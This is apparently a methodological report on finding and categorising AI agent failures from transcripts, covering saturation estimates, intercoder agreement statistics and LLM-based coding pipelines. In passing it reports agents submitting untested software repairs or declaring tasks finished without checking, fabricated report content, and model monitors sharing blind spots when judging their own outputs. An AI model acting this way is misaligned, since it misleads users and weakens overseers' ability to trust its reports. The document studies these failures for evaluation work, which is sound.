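Software testers who run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs also have to decide when to stop. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "Software Testing as Species Discovery", treats each input as a sighting and each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will trigger a new behaviour. The approach suits software because a computer can generate millions of inputs and decide whether two runs took the same path. In open coding,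 a person has to decide whether two failures belong to the same category, and usually has a few hundred failures at most.

### Finer codes, later saturation

The reader can change the estimates without opening another transcript, by splitting or merging categories. Suppose she decides that the two cases in one of her small categories are different failures and gives each its own category. She now has ten categories, six of them seen once and one seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 3.3% to 5%, and Chao1 rises from 13 to 28, or from 11 to 17.5 in its bias-corrected form. She can also lower the estimates, and even reach saturation, by merging her rare categories into broad ones.

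Guest and colleagues argue that their ratio reduces this problem, because finer coding increases both the number of new themes and the number of themes found in the first interviews. That helps when two researchers differ in how finely they code everything. But narrow categories are rarer than the broad ones they come from, so more of them tend to appear late. Guest and colleagues tested only single-level codebooks, and they say that researchers whose codebooks have several levels must decide which level to assess.

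Gao and colleagues did this for Act-ONOMY, the codebook of agent behaviour described earlier. Its three levels contain 10 broad actions such as planning and evaluating, 46 sub-actions, and 120 narrow "leaf" categories. To check for saturation, they had a language model apply the codebook to 116 sentences from seven research papers that they had set aside. No new actions appeared, and any new sub-actions were minor variations of existing ones. They concluded that the codebook had reached initial saturation for actions and was close to it for sub-actions. They hadn't expected the leaf categories to reach saturation, and new behaviours kept appearing at that level when they applied the codebook to 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers.

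The evidence for saturation at the upper levels is weaker than it may look. A language model that already has a codebook may fit an unfamiliar behaviour into an existing category, especially one as broad as "reasoning". The researchers had already used 30 of the 116 sentences to clarify their definitions. Before the check, they had also merged or removed infrequent codes, which reduced the leaf categories from 146 to 120. This makes a codebook easier to use, but Good-Turing and Chao1 rely on rare codes to estimate what is still missing. A team using these estimators should calculate them before merging or removing codes.

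Saturation at a broad level is also of little use to someone looking for new failures. In one transcript, Gao and colleagues found an agent that recognised it should test its software repair, noted that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the repair anyway. At the level of actions, the agent reasoned, evaluated and executed, and the codebook already covered all three. The failure appears only in the narrow labels and their order. It was worth following up. In a larger set of 32 transcripts, the agent recognised a limit of this kind and then submitted in four of 16 failed runs and one of 16 successful ones, although these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

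A reader who counts only new codes could conclude that nothing new is turning up while missing new combinations of old codes. When coding failures, she should put two in separate categories if they would lead to different repairs or tests. For example, the team will probably respond differently to an agent that can't test its work than to one that doesn't think to test it, so these should be separate categories even if that delays saturation.

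### Whether interpretation can run out

Braun and Clarke made a more basic objection in *To saturate or not to saturate?* (2021). In their reflexive version of thematic analysis, themes come from the researcher's interpretation, so another reading with a different question could always produce new ones. They therefore see the decision to stop as a judgement that depends on the study's purpose, and think saturation wrongly makes it look like a property of the data.

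The travel example partly supports them. The reader found the misread price in run 3 only when she reread the transcript with a new category in mind. No calculation based on the number of transcripts could have predicted this, because she had already coded that transcript. Saunders and colleagues make a related point about studies that cite saturation as evidence of trustworthy coding. Saturation follows directly from how the researcher codes, so it can't also be an independent check on the quality of the codes.

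Supporters of saturation can reasonably respond by claiming less for it. Guest and colleagues designed their measure for applied studies that ask a fairly narrow question and define every code, and they say it is untested for other approaches. Saunders and colleagues think it is too simple to divide qualitative methods into those where saturation applies and those where it doesn't. They want researchers to specify what they expect to become saturated and why that matters for the study.

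Failure categories are well suited to a narrow test of saturation, which is whether new transcripts add new categories. Once the reader has written the definitions, a colleague can check whether the next hundred transcripts contain a failure that fits none of them. A reader who claims saturation should therefore state which codebook they used, which pool of transcripts they drew from and how they chose from it. They can then claim to have found no further categories of this kind in these runs, which is much weaker than claiming to know how the agent fails. Rereading ten old transcripts with a new question in mind would be a useful extra check, since it can reveal gaps in the codebook that new transcripts might not.

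### Rare, severe failures and new models

All the stopping rules above ignore how serious a failure is, so they are more likely to catch common failures than rare ones. This is acceptable for a team that mostly wants fewer complaints, because a category still unseen after 300 random transcripts probably affects few customers. But the rules are a poor way to decide whether an agent might do something disastrous. In the AISI incident, one run out of 122 produced the most serious sequence of actions, and a reader could easily have reached saturation on the other 121.

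Rare failures matter more when a model is widely used. If people hold ten million conversations a day with a model, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about ten times a day. A random sample would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of including one case. Nobody can read that many closely, and even an automated reader would have to recognise a failure that nobody had described to it. To find such failures, the team has to try to provoke them or look where they are most likely, such as in runs where the agent had unusual permissions or a task that seemed impossible, though neither approach can show that none remain.

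The amount of reading should therefore depend on how much harm the agent could do as well as on how many new categories are appearing. The travel agent can waste a customer's money, so a few hundred transcripts and a limit on payments may be enough. An agent that can message strangers or change other people's software requires reading more transcripts and adding safeguards that work against failures nobody has found yet.

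A new model changes the pool of transcripts, so every figure calculated from the old pool is out of date. The four categories seen once and the two seen twice describe failures of the old agent. After an upgrade, some of these failures may become common and others may disappear, as AISI found when the newest models almost never triggered checks designed around older ones. A new tool or a rewritten prompt can have the same effect. Husain and Shankar recommend repeating the analysis after any such change, with at least 100 fresh transcripts, and reading 10 to 20 a week in between, mostly unusual ones.

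The travel team can keep its codebook after an upgrade, but it has to restart its count. The old categories might hide a new kind of failure, so the reader could code the first new transcripts without looking at them and then compare the results with the old categories.

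## What does agreement between coders show?

So far, one reader at the travel company has decided alone what counts as a failure and which category it belongs to. If a colleague sorted the same transcripts differently, the failure rates and the estimates of what remains unseen would change. The usual check is to measure intercoder agreement by having two or more people label the same transcripts independently and then comparing their labels.

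### Why 94% agreement can mean little

Suppose the reader and a colleague each look for a common failure in 100 transcripts, and then for a rare one.

| | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 47 | 2 |
| Only the reader marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the colleague marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 47 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
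| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts that both coders label the same way. It is a poor measure for the rare failure, because people who mark hardly anything will agree on most transcripts whatever they are looking for. A colleague who marked nothing at all would still agree with the reader on 95 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

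Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had marked as many transcripts as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the common failure, each coder marks half the transcripts, so random marking would produce 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement. For the rare failure, each coder marks 5%, so random marking would produce 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%. The coders' observed agreement is 3.5 percentage points above that, out of a possible 9.5. The colleague who marked nothing would get a kappa of 0.

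*ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, attributes lower kappas on its rare labels mainly to the small number of cases, not to broad disagreement. In the example, too, the coders differ on only six transcripts for each failure. But someone investigating a rare failure cares about the few transcripts that contain it. Of the eight transcripts that at least one coder marked for the rare failure, both coders marked only two. Each coder would report a failure rate of 5%, even though they disagree about most of these transcripts.

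With so few cases, kappa is also unstable. If each coder still marked five transcripts but they agreed on three instead of two, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.58. One more agreement on the common failure would only raise it from 0.88 to 0.92. Kappa can also be impossible to calculate. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two people labelled 12 runs, and neither thought a hallucination had decided the outcome of any run. Observed and chance agreement were then both 100%, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. A team can add suspected cases to the test set to avoid this, but the resulting kappa describes that set and not the whole pool. Publishing the four counts for each category next to its kappa is safest.

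Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders and allows missing labels, which helps when three people have each read only part of a collection. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement Dₑ that would result from dealing out all the coders' labels at random:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

A transcript labeled by only one person is excluded because there is no second label to compare. For the two failures above, alpha is also 0.88 and 0.37. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used alpha to measure agreement among three annotators who named the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it began. Before they discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

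Whether such values are good enough is a matter of convention. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, cite Krippendorff, who says that researchers customarily require at least 0.8 and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the annotators' choices of agent support only tentative conclusions, and their choices of step are too unreliable even for those. In a much-cited scale, Landis and Koch label anything from 0.61 to 0.8 "substantial", though they called the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary".

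### What MAST's 0.88 measures

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, their list of 14 failure categories in multi-agent systems. Their three annotators first applied a draft of the list to five transcripts and reached only 0.24. They went through those transcripts together and revised the list until they agreed on every category in every transcript. They then reached 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on another five. The average of these two scores is 0.88. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours, not counting the labelling itself.

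Using new transcripts in each round was good practice. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains that a coefficient is only meaningful for material that the coders label separately before discussing it, and MAST's annotators did this. Their coefficient of 0.88 is therefore decent evidence that people who have worked out the definitions together can apply them in the same way to unfamiliar transcripts.

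The agreement figure rests on only ten transcripts, however. With 14 categories, each annotator made 140 yes-or-no decisions, but only ten about any one category. A failure that occurs in 5% of transcripts has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten. The annotators could then agree perfectly that it was absent without showing that they would recognise it if it occurred. An average across categories can hide this gap.

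It is also unclear how much of the rise from 0.24 to 0.92 came from better definitions and how much from the annotators' shared understanding. An outsider with only the final codebook would probably do better than 0.24 because the definitions have improved, but would have missed ten hours of discussion. Comparing the labels of two newcomers who were given the codebook would help separate the two explanations.

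Agreement between coders doesn't show that a list of failures is complete. The annotators had to decide whether a transcript showed each listed failure, so they could have agreed every time even if the list omitted half of what went wrong. Revising a list to raise agreement may make it less complete. The easiest way to raise kappa is to merge or drop the categories that coders dispute, and they are more likely to dispute a newly noticed failure than a familiar one, such as an agent repeating a finished step. A team can guard against this by keeping the dropped categories, with their transcripts, in a separate file.

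The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79 for Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems that weren't used to build the list. This figure probably measures agreement between human annotators. The section on generalisation, which explains the procedure, describes an agreement study like the earlier ones, with no changes to the list afterwards, and the paper separately reports its LLM judge's agreement with experts as 0.77. However, the introduction gives the 0.79 straight after saying that the team applied the judge to these two systems, which suggests that it measures the judge. If the annotators were human, the 0.79 shows that people from the same project can apply the definitions consistently to new systems. It doesn't show whether those systems also failed in ways that the list doesn't cover.

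### When other teams use MAST

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, had an LLM judge assign MAST categories to more than 1,600 failed transcripts. In a human check, the judge's main label exactly matched the human one in 87.5% of cases. This suggests the categories are usable outside the original team, although the judge and the people checking it chose from the same 14 labels.

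Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had to change the categories more for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, their study of single agents that operate a computer through its screen. They removed the categories that require several agents, reinterpreted others, and ended up with nine. Two LLM judges agreed fairly well on whether a recorded failure was the agent's fault (kappa 0.71), but less well on its category (0.41).

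Two groups of people also reviewed 104 of the transcripts, including all those on which the LLM judges had disagreed. They reached a kappa of 0.59 with 85.6% raw agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 65%. That is plausible if they were judging whether the agent failed, since the answer is usually yes, but far too high for a choice among nine categories. The kappa therefore probably measures agreement on whether the agent failed, and the study does not show how well people agree on the adapted categories.

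To test what MAST leaves out, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures reported on GitHub into 65 types of their own and matched those types to MAST's 14 categories. Every MAST category matched at least one type, but 63% of the failures belonged to types that matched no MAST category. When they judged 50 randomly chosen failures individually rather than by type, they found 39 that MAST could not describe.

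Much of this gap arises because the GitHub reports include single agents, changed interfaces and broken infrastructure, while Cemri and colleagues studied multi-agent systems. Coverage is also partly a matter of judgement. For those 50 failures, matching types and inspecting each failure individually gave the same answer only 36 times, a kappa of about 0.32. Still, coders can apply a list with a kappa of 0.88 even if it omits most of what developers report about agents.

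### The dispute over measuring agreement

Many qualitative researchers don't measure agreement. McDonald and colleagues looked at qualitative papers published between 2016 and 2018 at two conferences on how people use computers, and found that about one in nine included a statistic such as kappa. They consider measuring agreement useful when several coders have to be consistent, when researchers apply an existing codebook, or when they report numbers. They advise against it when developing the codes is part of the work, when there is only one researcher, or when the coding needs little interpretation.

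By these guidelines, the travel team should measure agreement after open coding and before it counts failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents failed the people around them, followed this order. Its two authors open-coded 200 incidents and revised their codebook until it was stable. They then coded 139 incidents independently, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.95. This agreement justified letting one person code each of the remaining 556 incidents, which they divided between them.

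Braun and Clarke don't advocate multiple coders and reliability statistics for reflexive thematic analysis, and the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* has an entry on why. Reflexive analysis treats themes as interpretations, so there is no single correct set of labels for two coders to converge on. A high kappa may then show only that the coders have learned to read the data in the same way.

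*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failed multi-agent runs, shows that coders can agree and still be wrong, even when the question is technical. Three annotators independently diagnosed each of 536 failures. A fourth then read the full transcripts, along with the others' labels and evidence, and made the final diagnosis. This diagnosis matched all three annotators in 35% of cases and none of them in 19%. In 16 cases, the fourth annotator removed a category that all three had assigned. The fourth annotator may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the study did not treat unanimous labels as final.

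Critics also worry that requiring agreement makes the codes shallower. IAPHS's *Spotlight on Qualitative Methods* quotes the methodologist Janice Morse as saying that a second coder keeps the analysis "superficial, obvious, insignificant and trite". Less nuanced codes are easier to apply consistently, and a newcomer lacks the first coder's knowledge of the material. In the travel example, two people would quickly agree that the agent in run 2 "warns of scarcity". They would be less likely to agree that it mistook its own holds for other customers' bookings, because each would have to scroll back and count seats to notice the mistake. If the team had kept only the codes with the highest agreement, it might have lost its most useful category.

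Agreement can also have social causes. In *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, Halpin points to power dynamics, pressure to conform and bargaining within research teams. A junior annotator may adopt a senior colleague's reading during the discussion and apply it in the next round. Kappa would then rise whether or not that reading was right.

One reason to measure agreement is that other people have to use the results. If only one person codes the data, the results reflect that person's interpretation, as Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* notes. Lakens (2026) describes routinely double-coding scientific papers with a colleague, and finds it strange never to have considered doing the same with interviews. Agreement matters even more for failure categories than for interview themes, because developers will build tests from the failure categories.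 If two careful people can't agree on which transcripts belong to a category, nobody can tell whether a fix has made that failure rarer.

Low agreement can also show what is wrong with a definition. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examines a failure in which a model notices a necessary detail of a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. An LLM judge and native speakers of 11 languages labelled the same 179 transcripts. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.93), but hardly better than chance on whether the model had failed in this way (kappa 0.09).

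The category itself was usable. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on the transcripts for which they could give a definite answer. The judge had been using a broader definition, and when Beesetty gave it the human coders' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Without the comparison, Beesetty would have reported the category as the most common failure in all twelve models tested.

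That ranking was also weak because half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, but the procedure gave each failure only the first label that fitted. This category's share ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the procedure checked the categories. Two coders who must each choose one label can likewise disagree when both are right. The travel codebook avoids this by letting run 6 belong to two categories, and the team can calculate a separate kappa for each category.

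An overall agreement score can hide which categories coders disagree about. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared one annotator's labels with those from a written rule at three levels of detail and found kappas of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.68. At the most detailed level, 15 of the 23 disagreements involved one category, which covers fixes that are incomplete or have the wrong scope. A team with this result should rewrite that category's definition and can probably leave the others alone.

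Disagreement between coders sometimes reveals something new. Beesetty's judge reported the failure 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, and much of the excess came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost an essential clause. The question no longer matched the reference answer, and the judge attributed the mismatch to the models' reasoning. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats disagreement as information and keeps the annotators' different views of why a system failed. The travel team would lose this information if it settled every dispute by majority vote and recorded only the winning label.

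Both sides therefore have a point, and much of the conflict disappears if the team measures agreement only after it has a codebook. But leaving out the statistic doesn't make an analysis more thoughtful. Researchers often describe their own background and position instead, and *Performing Rigor* (2026), which draws on 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that this can also become a formality.

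### Measuring what each reader finds

Agreeing about a failure that someone has already pointed out is much easier than finding the same failure independently. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied errors that occur during a run without deciding its outcome. Two annotators reviewed 45 transcripts in which an LLM judge had marked possible errors. Of the 73 marked errors that both reviewed, both accepted 64, or 88%. The annotators also found 21 errors that the judge had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

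Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose each annotator found 13 of the 21 errors, with five in common. The second annotator then found five of the first one's 13, or 38%. If she found 38% of all the errors that the judge missed, her 13 imply a total of about 34, so about 13 have not been found by anyone. The estimate would be lower if one annotator had found more of the 21 errors than the other.

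However, the estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to notice, and some are hard for everyone to notice. Noticing the errors that only one annotator found often required connecting distant parts of a transcript, such as a claim about a test and the much earlier evidence for it. Some of the gap also comes from different ways of counting, since one annotator might mark every repetition of an error and another only the first.

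Huang and colleagues told the coders that nobody expected them to agree perfectly during open coding, and that diversity in their codes was valuable. Such a team still needs to see what each person contributed. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, pool everyone's codes, merge those with the same meaning, and compare each coder with the pool. Suppose three people at the travel company open-code the same 50 transcripts and produce 20 different codes between them.

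| | Codes found | Share of the pool | Found by nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 14 | 70% | 6 |
| Her colleague | 10 | 50% | 3 |
| A customer support worker | 8 | 40% | 2 |

Eleven of the 20 codes each came from only one person. This would lower a measure of agreement, but for discovery it is a good reason to have several readers and suggests that a fourth would add more codes. Chen and colleagues call the share of the pooled codes that a coder found "coverage" and the coder's contribution of unique codes "novelty". Their version of coverage gives more weight to codes that several people found and less influence to people who write a great many codes. They also measure overlap, which is how much a coder's codes have in common with the others', and divergence, which is how differently the codes are distributed.

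A test of the method used 127 messages from an online community, with four human coders and four machine coders, which were the same language model with different instructions. One of the machine coders was then replaced with deliberately bad ones. One of these had read an unrelated conversation, which was clear from its scores. Its coverage was 36%, its overlap was only 16%, and its divergence rose sharply. Another was told to produce far too many codes. It scored 79% for coverage and 68% for novelty, and its divergence looked normal. A coder who labels everything can therefore score well on coverage, so a team should also look at the number of codes.

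The pool also contains only what this group found, so three readers with the same training could each have high coverage and still miss the same failures. A unique code may be an insight or a mistake, and someone has to reread the transcript to find out which. Before counting codes, the team must also decide whether to merge similar ones, such as "warns of scarcity" and "creates urgency".

A more demanding test is whether separate teams build similar codebooks from the same data. Huang and colleagues' study comes fairly close to this, although it asked a different question from MAST's, because 1,048 of its 1,828 transcripts came from the MAST collection. Three annotators open-coded a random 45 of the 1,828 and produced eight types of error. Some resemble MAST categories, such as misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong action. Others have no clear counterpart in MAST, including invented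 information, which made up 15% of the errors that an LLM judge later labelled in the full set.

Huang and colleagues knew MAST and were looking for errors that didn't decide the outcome, so this was not a clean replication. A fairer comparison would have two teams code the same transcripts with the same question, without access to each other's lists. Each team could then try to place the other's failure cases in its own codebook, and the cases that didn't fit would show where the codebooks differ. The travel company could do this on a small scale by giving the eight runs to the support worker without the codebook. If the support worker also noticed that the agent had held four of the five seats in run 2, the discovery would depend less on one reader's judgment. Even if the support worker missed it, anyone could still check the holds in the transcript.

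## Can a language model do the coding?

More readers find more failures, but the travel company's agent produces 4,000 transcripts a month. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 22 minutes per transcript, and at that rate one month's transcripts would take a person nearly 1,500 hours. A language model can open-code a transcript for less than four cents, so several teams have used one for some or all of the coding.

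### How AutoTraceGT works

AutoTraceGT, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a language model for every stage of grounded theory, with different instructions for each.

1. **Open coding.** The model reads one transcript in chunks of 50 messages. It divides each chunk into episodes and gives each episode a code of two to five words, with the step numbers, a quotation and a short memo. It then writes a summary of three or four sentences, which it receives along with the next chunk.
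2. **Axial coding.** After 30 transcripts, the model groups the codes into categories and defines them. It notes whether each category appears in failed runs, successful runs or both, proposes relations between categories, and lists the codes that fit nowhere.
3. **Managing the codebook.** A "manager" compares the new categories with the existing ones and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag them. It logs a reason for each decision.
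4. **Stopping.** The system reads further batches until additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two rounds running.
5. **Theory.** Using only the codebook and the log, the model picks a core category and writes a short explanation of why runs succeed or fail.

A complete codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91. For a set of web-browsing tasks, the resulting theory was that agents fail when they click something and then declare the task finished without checking the result. The outcomes supported this theory, since that pattern was associated with failure even though clicking visible buttons was associated with success. The finding is useful, but it resembles the weak checking that Cemri and colleagues had already found by hand.

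The instructions are meant to stop the model from forcing familiar ideas onto the transcripts. They ban technical terms such as "hallucination" and tell the model to rewrite any code it could have written before reading the transcripts. But they also give examples of good codes, including "persists without adjusting strategy". On GAIA, a set of research and reasoning questions, the system's core category was "persistent repetition without adaptation", so the example may have suggested the finding. However, when Lu and colleagues changed the instructions' examples and wording in a test on another dataset, the codebooks differed about as little as when they changed only the order of the transcripts.

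Reading in chunks creates a different problem, because the model can miss connections between distant steps. In the Lyon run, the agent guessed the currency forty steps before it cited the guess as evidence. If each step takes two messages, a tool call and its result, the guess and the citation are about 80 messages apart and can't be in the same chunk. The model could connect them only if its summaries mentioned the guess, but the guess looked harmless when the model wrote the first summary.

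### Comparison with human lists

Lu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini code 200 failed runs from three benchmarks, then compared its categories with the lists human experts had written.

| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Runs explained | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

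Recall is the share of human categories that match one of the system's, and precision is the share of the system's categories that match a human one. The last row gives the share of runs in which some category covered the experts' written explanation of the failure. Some percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed categories (75% of 15 is 11.25), so they are best treated as approximate. In 42% of the GAIA runs, no category in the codebook covered the experts' explanation.

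Low precision could be a good sign for discovery, because a category missing from the human list may be new. AutoTraceGT produced 17 such categories. One covers agents on ALFWorld that take no action when the task requires one, and another covers agents on GAIA that announce a new plan and then carry on as before. The experts had assigned each failure to one module of the agent, such as planning or action, so their list had no category for failures between two modules.

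GPT-5 decided which categories matched. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the same pairs and agreed with GPT-5 about as well as with each other (kappa 0.66 and 0.76, compared with 0.74). GPT-5 tended to be too strict, rejecting seven matches that both students accepted and accepting one that both rejected, which suggests that the true recall is somewhat higher than measured. However, strict judging also makes the system look more original. A category counts as new when GPT-5 rejects every possible match on the human list, so a few wrong rejections can make a failure already on that list count as new.

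The students also reviewed the 17 unmatched categories. They accepted all 17 as real behaviours and agreed that 14 were failures. But they read the system's memos along with the excerpts, so they were judging whether the memos were convincing, and they might not have found the same patterns in the transcripts on their own.

A much simpler method found over half of the human categories. When GPT-5-mini read as many transcripts as would fit in one prompt and listed categories in a single pass, its recall was 60.0% on ALFWorld, 54.5% on GAIA and 63.6% on WebShop. Its precision on ALFWorld was 70.0%, higher than AutoTraceGT's. AutoTraceGT's better recall may come from its repeated rounds, but its codebooks were also longer, which gave them more chances to match a human category.

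Lu and colleagues also tested whether the categories help predict failure from the first half of a run. They trained a classifier on which categories appeared, then compared it with a language model's direct prediction and with a classifier that used a codebook written by a model from a few example transcripts. AutoTraceGT's codebook alone beat both alternatives in six of the twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, but never on Tau-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Using both codebooks together beat the alternatives in ten of the twelve. The best score was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

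The categories therefore carry some information about outcomes, but the simpler codebook included things that AutoTraceGT's lacked. The score also doesn't reflect whether a codebook finds failures in runs that pass. A category that identified the failure in the Lyon run wouldn't have improved the score, because the agent's total was right.

### What merging first can hide

The manager is instructed to merge a new category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible. This policy reduces the number of additions by design, and the system stops when additions become rare. To check whether the policy had produced the apparent saturation, Lu and colleagues repeated one analysis with instructions that treated adding and merging equally. The share of additions hardly changed, from 12.5% to 12.9%, but the final codebook had 26 categories instead of 20.

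The two codebooks had a similarity of 0.957, while unrelated codebooks score about 0.79. But the score compares the average meaning of each codebook, so it can stay high even when one has six extra categories. For someone looking for unanticipated failures, those six categories matter more than the overall similarity. Some of them may have come from extra reading, since the repeat run had no early stopping.

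The manager's log shows that "Edit application errors" grew this way. The category began with nine cases from a software-repair agent and reached 84 by absorbing ten proposed categories. It now includes edits to the wrong file, broken syntax, duplicated code and speculative changes. An agent that edits the wrong file needs a different remedy from one that breaks the indentation, and Lu and colleagues had criticised the experts' label "inefficient plan" for lumping failures together in this way. In the travel example, a manager with the same policy could easily have merged the misread seat count in run 2 into "pressure to buy" and logged a sensible reason for the merge.

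The stopping rule is also fairly loose. A round with ten decisions still counts towards stopping if the manager adds a new category. GAIA and WebShop had only 50 transcripts each, or two batches at 30 per batch. Nearly everything in a first batch is new, so if the usual settings applied, the system ran out of transcripts before it could meet the rule. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't identical to saturation as qualitative researchers understand it.

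### Blind spots that models share

AutoTraceGT's results are fairly stable. Lu and colleagues ran it three times, on separate sets of transcripts, for each combination of four models and three datasets. Codebooks from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for codebooks from different combinations. Different models produced overlapping codebooks from the same dataset. The categories therefore depend on the transcripts, rather than being stock phrases a model would apply to any agent.

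However, all four models came from OpenAI. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini 3 Flash coded the software-repair transcripts and typically finished with 11 categories. This shows that another company's model can complete the process, but not that it finds the same failures. Lu and colleagues say they can't rule out biases that all leading models share, and they want people to review the categories as hypotheses. They also tested the system only on single agents and English-language transcripts.

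Repeating the analysis can't reveal a failure that all the models overlook, because their codebooks will agree in leaving it out. Models may overlook the same behaviour because they learned from similar text, or because they would behave that way themselves. METR's AI readers give some reason to worry about the second possibility, since they ran on the same model as agents in the Hugging Face incident and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

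Disagreement between models is more informative. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), agreement between two AI coders exceeded 0.85 on every dataset and label. When they gave conflicting labels or at least one couldn't decide, average accuracy was only 0.60. A team can therefore send such cases to a person, but it gets no warning when both models make the same mistake.

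### Five models as coders

Using models from several companies should make shared blind spots less likely. OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025) used models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, a study of agents that search the web and write long reports. The team built a list of 14 failure categories from about 1,000 of these reports.

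The coding wasn't entirely open. The five coders received each run with a model's analysis of what had gone wrong in it. They also received three sample categories based on earlier work, including MAST. One of these, failing to understand what the user wanted, became one of the final 14 categories.

The number of codes varied widely between models. On one group of runs, Grok 4 produced 29 codes and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 477. Qwen3-Max-Preview produced 19 codes on one group and 364 on the other. The five models produced 1,568 codes in total, counting overlaps, and the team reduced these to 51 by merging similar codes and discarding rare ones. Discarding rare codes removes a lot of noise, but it can also remove a failure that only one model found, which cancels much of the benefit of using five.

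People contributed mainly after this stage. They worked with a model to group the 51 codes into categories. Three experts then tested the categories in three rounds, independently labelling 24 runs in the first and 54 in each of the other two. After each round, they spent about five hours settling disagreements and refining the definitions. The procedure did not include open coding by a person, so a failure that all five models missed could enter the list only if an expert noticed it while labelling.

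The analysis that the OPPO team published as an example contains a serious mistake. An agent had written that two plugins for the note-taking app Obsidian were archived in July 2025, and that Obsidian had an official core plugin called Bases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated the analysis, labeled the dates "entirely false future events" and the plugin nonexistent. But the paper appeared five months after July 2025, and Obsidian did release Bases as a core plugin that year. Gemini seems to have treated anything unfamiliar as invented.

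Models whose training data end at about the same time could all make this mistake, even if they come from different companies. The mistake could also have inflated the team's largest category, "strategic content fabrication", which made up 19% of failures, although the experts may have caught some of these errors. Many of these cases were probably real fabrications. One report listed an audited annual return of 30.2% over twenty years for an investor's family fund, although such figures are generally not public. But "strategic" implies an intention to mislead, which nobody can determine from a transcript.

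### Starting from the user's reaction

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for failures in real ChatGPT conversations, using data from users whose settings allow it. Reasoning models search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They consider whether ChatGPT did something that could have caused the change, and quote their evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into common themes.

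In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT ended nearly every message with the same offer over eight turns, until the user told it to stop. Each offer was harmless, so a judge that read one message at a time would have missed the problem.

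Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, so mood is a useful signal for choosing which conversations to read. But many of the failures had been anticipated, in the sense used here, because a rule already covered them. The repeated offers come closest to a new category, since Sheahan classes them as only a borderline violation.

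In one of two checks of the method, OpenAI tested whether it could find known differences between models. Without a description of the expected differences, the reasoning models found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and release notes. This shows that the method can detect real differences, but an unfamiliar finding would still need its own evidence.

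The other check compared the models' judgements with labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. The test conversations contained more problems than ordinary use does, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the models flag in practice. GPT-5 also judged some answers it had written itself, so in this check, too, shared blind spots may have hidden problems that an independent reader would notice.

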